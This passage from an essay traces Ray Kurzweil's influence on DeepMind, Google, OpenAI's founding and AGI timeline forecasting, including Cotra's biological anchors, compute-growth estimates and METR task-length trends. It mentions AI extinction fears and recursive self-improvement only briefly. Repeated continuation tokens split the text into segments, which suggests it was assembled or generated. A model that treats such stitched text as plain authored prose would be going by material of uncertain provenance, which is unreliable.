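Kurzweil, Yudkowsky's institute and the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, in 2006. By 2012 it drew hundreds of people. They included engineers from Google and IBM, hedge-fund analysts and defence contractors, according to an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, Michael Vassar, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, predicted that either robots would kill you and everyone you love, or you would live forever.

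DeepMind found its first large investor through this circle. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and another of DeepMind's three founders, to the 2010 Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis walking nervously to a podium in San Francisco that August to talk about ways of building AGI.

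Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Thiel, as Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*. Hassabis had been one of the world's best chess players under 14. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

Kurzweil had helped to create the conference, and his book had shaped the beliefs of the man who took Hassabis there. Both contributed to DeepMind's start, though Yudkowsky made the introduction. Thiel does not seem to have been betting on Kurzweil's timetable. According to a second review of Mallaby's history, also titled *Book review*, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it was too expensive and too mainstream.

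About two years after meeting Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not considered this danger. *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that he put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor the danger. Musk's fear of AI seems to owe more to Hassabis than to anything Kurzweil wrote.

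### Larry Page and Kurzweil's job at Google

Larry Page, who co-founded Google with Sergey Brin, knew Kurzweil for years before hiring him, and the two worked together on a study of solar power's future. In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, creator of the XPRIZE competitions, founded Singularity University on a NASA campus in California. Unlike a conventional university, it ran a nine-week summer programme for graduate students and short courses for executives, some of which cost as much as $25,000, according to *Singularity Schtick*, a sceptical 2010 column in Scientific American.

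The column also credits Brin and Page with helping Kurzweil establish the school. In its 2011 profile of Kurzweil, Time called Google a founding sponsor and mentioned that Page had spoken at the school the year before. Singularity University bought the Summit from Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and later became a for-profit company that sells courses and events to executives. Google's sponsorship shows that Page and Brin thought Kurzweil's ideas were worth teaching, but not which of those ideas they believed.

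In July 2012 Kurzweil met Page to discuss his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, which argues that the neocortex works as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that engineers could imitate. Page had already read a draft. *Deep learning* (2013) reports that Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build a computer that could understand language and draw inferences on its own, and that this would clearly require data and computing on Google's scale. He asked Page to invest. According to CSQ's *Ray Kurzweil*, Page replied, "Why don't you do it here at Google?" Kurzweil's job description there was to "bring natural language understanding to Google".

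Kurzweil started as a director of engineering at Google on 17 December 2012, aged 64. In AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), Google's research director, Peter Norvig, praised Kurzweil's reading machine for the blind and his "ambitious, long-term thinking". Norvig's statement suggests that Google wanted Kurzweil at least as much for his work as an inventor as for his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

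Kurzweil's team tried to make search engines work from the ideas in a text, not just its keywords. In *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief* (2014), he said he wanted people to be able to hold a conversation with a search engine and give it complex tasks. In 2017 the team supplied a model that suggests short replies in Gmail, and in 2018 it released Talk to Books, which answered questions with passages from a large collection of books. The main advance in language processing, however, came from other Google researchers, several of them in the Google Brain group, who published the transformer in 2017. Nearly all large language models are based on that design. By 2024 Kurzweil's title at Google was principal researcher and "AI visionary".

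Google's spending also suggests that Kurzweil was not central to its plans. Around the time it hired him, Google paid $44 million for a company made up of the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students. It then bought DeepMind for $650 million. Metz and colleagues trace Page's interest in DeepMind to a demonstration of its system playing old Atari games.

Page believed that people could build AI before Kurzweil took the job at Google. In a lecture in February 2007, he guessed that the brain's algorithms "weren't all that complicated" and that people could eventually approximate them (recorded in Modha, 2007, *Google and AI*). Kurzweil had made a similar argument in his 2005 book, so he could already have influenced Page by then, but he did not have to convince him in 2012.

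### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Page's views on the future of humanity are known mainly from an argument with Musk. In Metz and colleagues' version, the two argued at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

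The account has sources other than Musk. Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who had been at the party, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who also heard the two men argue, described the same insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The date is less certain. Fortune (2023), following Isaacson's biography, reports that at Musk's birthday party in 2013 the two argued about whether AI could replace humans. Musk often stayed at Page's house and kept raising the subject late at night, so they may well have had the argument more than once.

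Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a harsher version from his testimony. Musk said that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

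That is a much more extreme position than the one Metz and colleagues describe, in which people merge with machines, and it comes from a litigant with reason to make Google sound dangerous. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk worried about safety mostly when someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The verdict did not settle whose account was right, because the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026).

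The quarrel probably helped to bring about OpenAI, but a single insult doesn't fully explain it. A few weeks after the 2015 party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, then the head of a start-up incubator, and several researchers, and they founded the lab at the end of that year. According to pretrial evidence summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies run by Page, Brin and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk was also angry at losing DeepMind to Google. He testified that Page stopped speaking to him only after he hired the scientist Ilya Sutskever away from Google, which would put the final break after the founding had begun.

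Page does not credit Kurzweil in any of these accounts. Kurzweil shares the idea that people will merge with machines, and Page had certainly heard it from him. But the idea that machines might acceptably replace people differs from Kurzweil's view and is closer to Moravec's view of robots as our successors. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who groups Page with Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as people whose views range from wanting posthuman successors to replace our species to not minding if they do. This grouping can show that the men hold similar views, but it can't show that any of them learned those views from another.

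### Endorsements and the word "Singularity"

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, endorsed Kurzweil's 2005 book by calling him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. That opinion does not seem to have guided Gates's judgement of large language models, the technology that later mattered most. At a dinner in 2022, he told Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI that he doubted the models could work and would remain sceptical until one could do something like pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they brought GPT-4 to his house, and it got 59 of 60 questions right. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, called Kurzweil's 2024 book essential reading in an endorsement. Such endorsements show that powerful people respected Kurzweil, though people write them for many reasons, including friendship.

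Use of the word "Singularity" is even weaker evidence of Kurzweil's influence. In a 2025 *Coffee Break* column in Naked Capitalism, a former colleague of Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, recalls that Son talked to him obsessively about AI and the singularity ten years before ChatGPT. SoftBank later put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Son was an early believer, but the colleague does not mention Kurzweil in this recollection.

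Altman has used the word "singularity" in several ways. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the change would be gradual. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which closely resembles Kurzweil's picture. In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). By December he was placing it in the future, telling the *a16z* podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

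In that podcast, released on 6 December, Altman also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He was not very confident that a company could start this process at full speed without something going wrong for people. He wanted governments to limit how far models could get ahead of human intelligence, so that people could still understand them and predict what would happen. He added that the limits need not last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

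His hope that people will catch up resembles Kurzweil's, but the danger he describes is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Many of the people building AI now use the word "singularity" in this sense, which is older than Kurzweil's. Axios, too, defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Musk says that we are already in it, while Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in its "foothills" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential".

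### Whether they would have acted the same without him

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that Kurzweil changed very little. The 2012 bidding for AI researchers is good evidence for that view. The Chinese company Baidu approached Hinton first and kept bidding until Google won at $44 million, and Microsoft stayed in until the price was well above $30 million. Zuckerberg offered DeepMind's founders more than Google did, but would not accept their conditions on military use and outside oversight. These companies had seen neural networks suddenly get much better at recognising objects, and could see the commercial value of this without a theory of history.

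The argument is weaker for the years before 2012, when there were few results to attract investors and people mostly built AGI companies because they already believed in AGI. Legg was one of them, and he names the book he got his dates from. He might have found similar dates elsewhere, since Vinge and others had already published theirs, but he would have had to come across them and take them seriously. In 2001, that was more likely to happen with a bestselling book by a respected inventor than with a mailing list.

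Legg is cautious about such claims. When Patel asked where AI would be without DeepMind, he said the company had perhaps sped things up a bit, but that much of the progress would have come before long anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had it.

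## From brain-equivalent computers to compute-based timelines, 2009 to 2026

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made separate sets of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two of those years have passed, so critics can check the predictions for them before considering those for 2029.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, which put 86 percent in the first two groups. He called a prediction essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a few years, and he thought this fair because the book gave its dates by decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he gave 102 of 108 predictions a passing grade.

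Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their blouses.

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Sotala, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, from a website where volunteers earn points, rated 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent.

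Scores this far apart suggest that the results depend heavily on how graders read and divide the text. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second true, and complained that the second was trivial. Armstrong thought even a score of 30 percent was much better than chance because many of the predictions were specific, but he had no way to calculate the chance rate. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

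Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. About 24 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and 65 percent were false or weakly false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch.

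Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but too early. If his predictions run ten years late, his 2029 date becomes 2039, but if everything takes twice as long as he expected, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty and the date is 2059. Although Kurzweil's theory is about hardware, another reader noticed that he mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation had arrived roughly on time for 2019, while carbon-nanotube chips had not.

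### The hardware curve

In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that computing power per dollar had followed a perfectly smooth double exponential for 110 years. By 2023 his fitted curve required it to grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, estimates a lower long-run rate, a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades.

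Kurzweil's curve puts the computing power that $1,000 bought in 2000 at 10^9.4 calculations per second (cps). At the slower rate of 1.5 times a year, that would have risen about 11,000-fold by 2023, to 10^13.5 cps. He had forecast 10^16 cps for 2023, his estimate for a human brain, which is some 400 times more. At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy that much computing only around 2037.

A calculation based on a real product gives a similar result. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in October 2022 at $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer.

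Kurzweil could fairly object that a brain does not need 32-bit arithmetic. In 2001 he assumed that the simpler calculations in neural networks would be at least a hundred times cheaper. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he reported that specialised neural computers already ran about a thousand times faster than neural networks simulated on ordinary PCs, though that compares speed, not cost. Applying the full factor of a hundred to the 1.5 trend moves the date from 2037 to about 2026, only three years later than he forecast.

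The gain appears smaller with the RTX 4090. Its 8-bit mode, which suits neural networks, is about eight times as fast as its 32-bit mode. That brings it to 4 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, about one twenty-fifth of the brain estimate. If performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, hardware would reach that estimate around 2030.

Depending on the allowance, Kurzweil's hardware date is three to fourteen years too early. The steady growth rate is a bigger problem for his theory than the delay. His formula gives a growth rate of 1.5 times a year for about 1971 and requires that rate to keep rising. If the rate has stayed near 1.5, computing has grown exponentially but not double-exponentially.

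### Whether hardware can date a mind

Paul Allen raised the objection from software before these measurements were made, in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Allen mostly disagreed with Kurzweil about how fast brain science and AI were progressing. He described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to go further, a need that faster computers do not remove.

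Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. He also argued that software improves exponentially, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, equivalent to doubling every year.

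Allen had a good case against copying the brain, but researchers did not have to wait for advances in neuroscience, because they built large language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil's example of the planning problem has held up better than his argument from the genome, since algorithms turned out to matter more than hardware.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) went further and argued that nobody can use the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive, even with perfect hardware forecasts. Much of the essay is an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who had predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but no human-level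 AI followed.

Yudkowsky says the date AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge. The better the designers understand what they are doing, the less hardware they need. AI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing power meets this falling requirement, but forecasters can graph only the supply. In Yudkowsky's view, Kurzweil makes the same mistake with his 2023 date for a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer as Moravec did with his 2010 date.

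Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. People can see that chips and neurons use energy very differently, and he thinks they would see that the two also use computation very differently if they knew how either one turned it into thought. He had made a similar forecast himself in 1999, when he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off.

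AI Impacts' list shows that people have often tried this. In 1970, Good expected human-level AI in about 1993, partly based on the number of neurons in the brain. In 1978, Moravec expected affordable brain-equivalent hardware within ten years, with thinking machines to follow if software kept pace. These failures are strong evidence that brain-equivalent hardware is not enough, but they do not show that computing power is a poor guide to AI progress. A forecaster could still use it if she also estimated the other two factors.

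### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, attempted this in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which was one of the main works Yudkowsky criticized. "TAI" is transformative AI, or AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Cotra also used the brain as a yardstick, but she asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system.

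The difference is large because training means trying a task, or watching examples of it, an enormous number of times. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain. If each attempt at its task took days or more of thinking, training it in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth.

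Nobody knew how much training was enough, so Cotra used six estimates, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the anchors' central values in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
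| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from a quarter of an hour to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

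The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizon is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, and the table shows why, since moving from the short to the long horizon multiplies the compute required by 100,000.

She then estimated when a company could afford each amount, using separate trends for price, spending and algorithms. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. According to Epoch AI, the resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent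 before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050, but it is closer to 2055 in Karnofsky's summary.

Cotra's method answers part of Yudkowsky's criticism. It gives knowledge of algorithms its own trend and represents the unknown link between computing and intelligence with a range of thirteen orders of magnitude instead of a single number. Yudkowsky replied that averaging her anchors did not help, because the way researchers would actually build AI had no useful relation to any of them. Her wide range also made her forecast much harder to refute than Kurzweil's prediction of 2029.

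Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compared the forecast with five years of data. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines the computation used with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Her estimates of spending and price were close, but she did not account for companies letting training runs last longer. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithmic efficiency, which grew about threefold a year, while she had assumed a factor of 1.3.

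Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, about a 1.7-fold improvement per year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it directly, as they can at a narrow benchmark. This was a sensible worry, but matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks.

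The forecast depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. From there, training compute would reach 10^35 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range, in about 2042 if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, or about 2032 if it grew by a factor of 10.7.

The review cites a more elaborate version of the same correction. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that included AI speeding up its own development, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. That is a year from Kurzweil's date, but the calculation uses quantities that Kurzweil's fitted curve does not contain.

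Astral Codex Ten also reconsidered the critics. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, and none had by early 2026. But he was right that AI would come sooner than 2050. He had argued that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, had complained that Cotra was overconfident because she used fixed values for uncertain trends. That criticism holds up well, since she gave less than a 10 percent chance to the dates many forecasters now think most likely.

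### Where the growth comes from

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three yearly factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They multiply these to get 11.25, then round down to 10 because each number is uncertain. If that rate continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, with hardware alone contributing a factor of 58.

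Factors that multiply are easiest to compare by their logarithms. On that scale, hardware improvement, the trend behind Kurzweil's hardware dates, contributes 17 percent of the growth. Investment contributes 38 percent and algorithms 45 percent. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate, in which algorithms improve sixfold each year, and hardware's share would then be closer to an eighth.

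Kurzweil also included spending in his equations and stressed algorithms in his reply to Allen. But his fitted curve implies that spending on computation grows by only 1.2 percent a year, whereas investment in AI hardware has grown by 150 percent. He had no curve for algorithms.

These omissions made up for his error about hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Kurzweil's hardware curve implied only a 2.1-fold fall each year. A thousand dollars buys far fewer calculations than he predicted, but each calculation accomplishes much more.

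Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what AI can do. If AI took over AI research, growth could become hyperbolic for a time, before physical and economic limits slowed it. They write that this possibility led Kurzweil to devote two books to the Singularity, though he rejects hyperbolic growth.

### From the brain to measured tasks

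Newer forecasts can avoid comparisons with the brain because AI abilities can now be measured. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A forecaster can plot this length against models' release dates and extend the line. According to Astral Codex Ten, models in early 2026 were doing tasks that take people hours and were about to reach tasks that take a full day.

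The graph shows what models do rather than what they run on, so it avoids the step from computing power to intelligence that Moravec got wrong. But the forecaster still has to choose a threshold for task length. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself when it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. The choice of threshold matters less than it did for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction, because at a fast rate of growth weeks and months are only a few doublings apart. Tests with clear right answers may also overstate how well a model handles ordinary work.

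Other methods still give later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models built on computing trends centred on the 2030s in early 2026. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. These answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do people's jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years.

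Some forecasters expect AGI much sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, they include leaders of the main AI laboratories, who predicted in early 2026 that it would arrive in one to four years, between 2027 and 2030. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029, which looked extravagant in 1999, is within the laboratory leaders' range and two years later than the scenario's date.

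AI's achievements in 2026 make such dates easier to believe. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time. AI also ported Bun, a 500,000-line program, to another programming language in under two weeks, and found and helped patch nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux. Few people could do these tasks, but AI's success at them does not show that one system can do everything a typical person can, which Legg's definition of AGI requires.

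Kurzweil's 2029 prediction has a more specific test. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

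In a two-hour conversation, a judge has time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, so passing is much harder than fooling someone in a short chat. The computer also has to hide its superhuman abilities, since producing a new proof in ten minutes would show the judge that it wasn't human. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet, which runs until 2029, even if a system that fails the test transforms scientific research.
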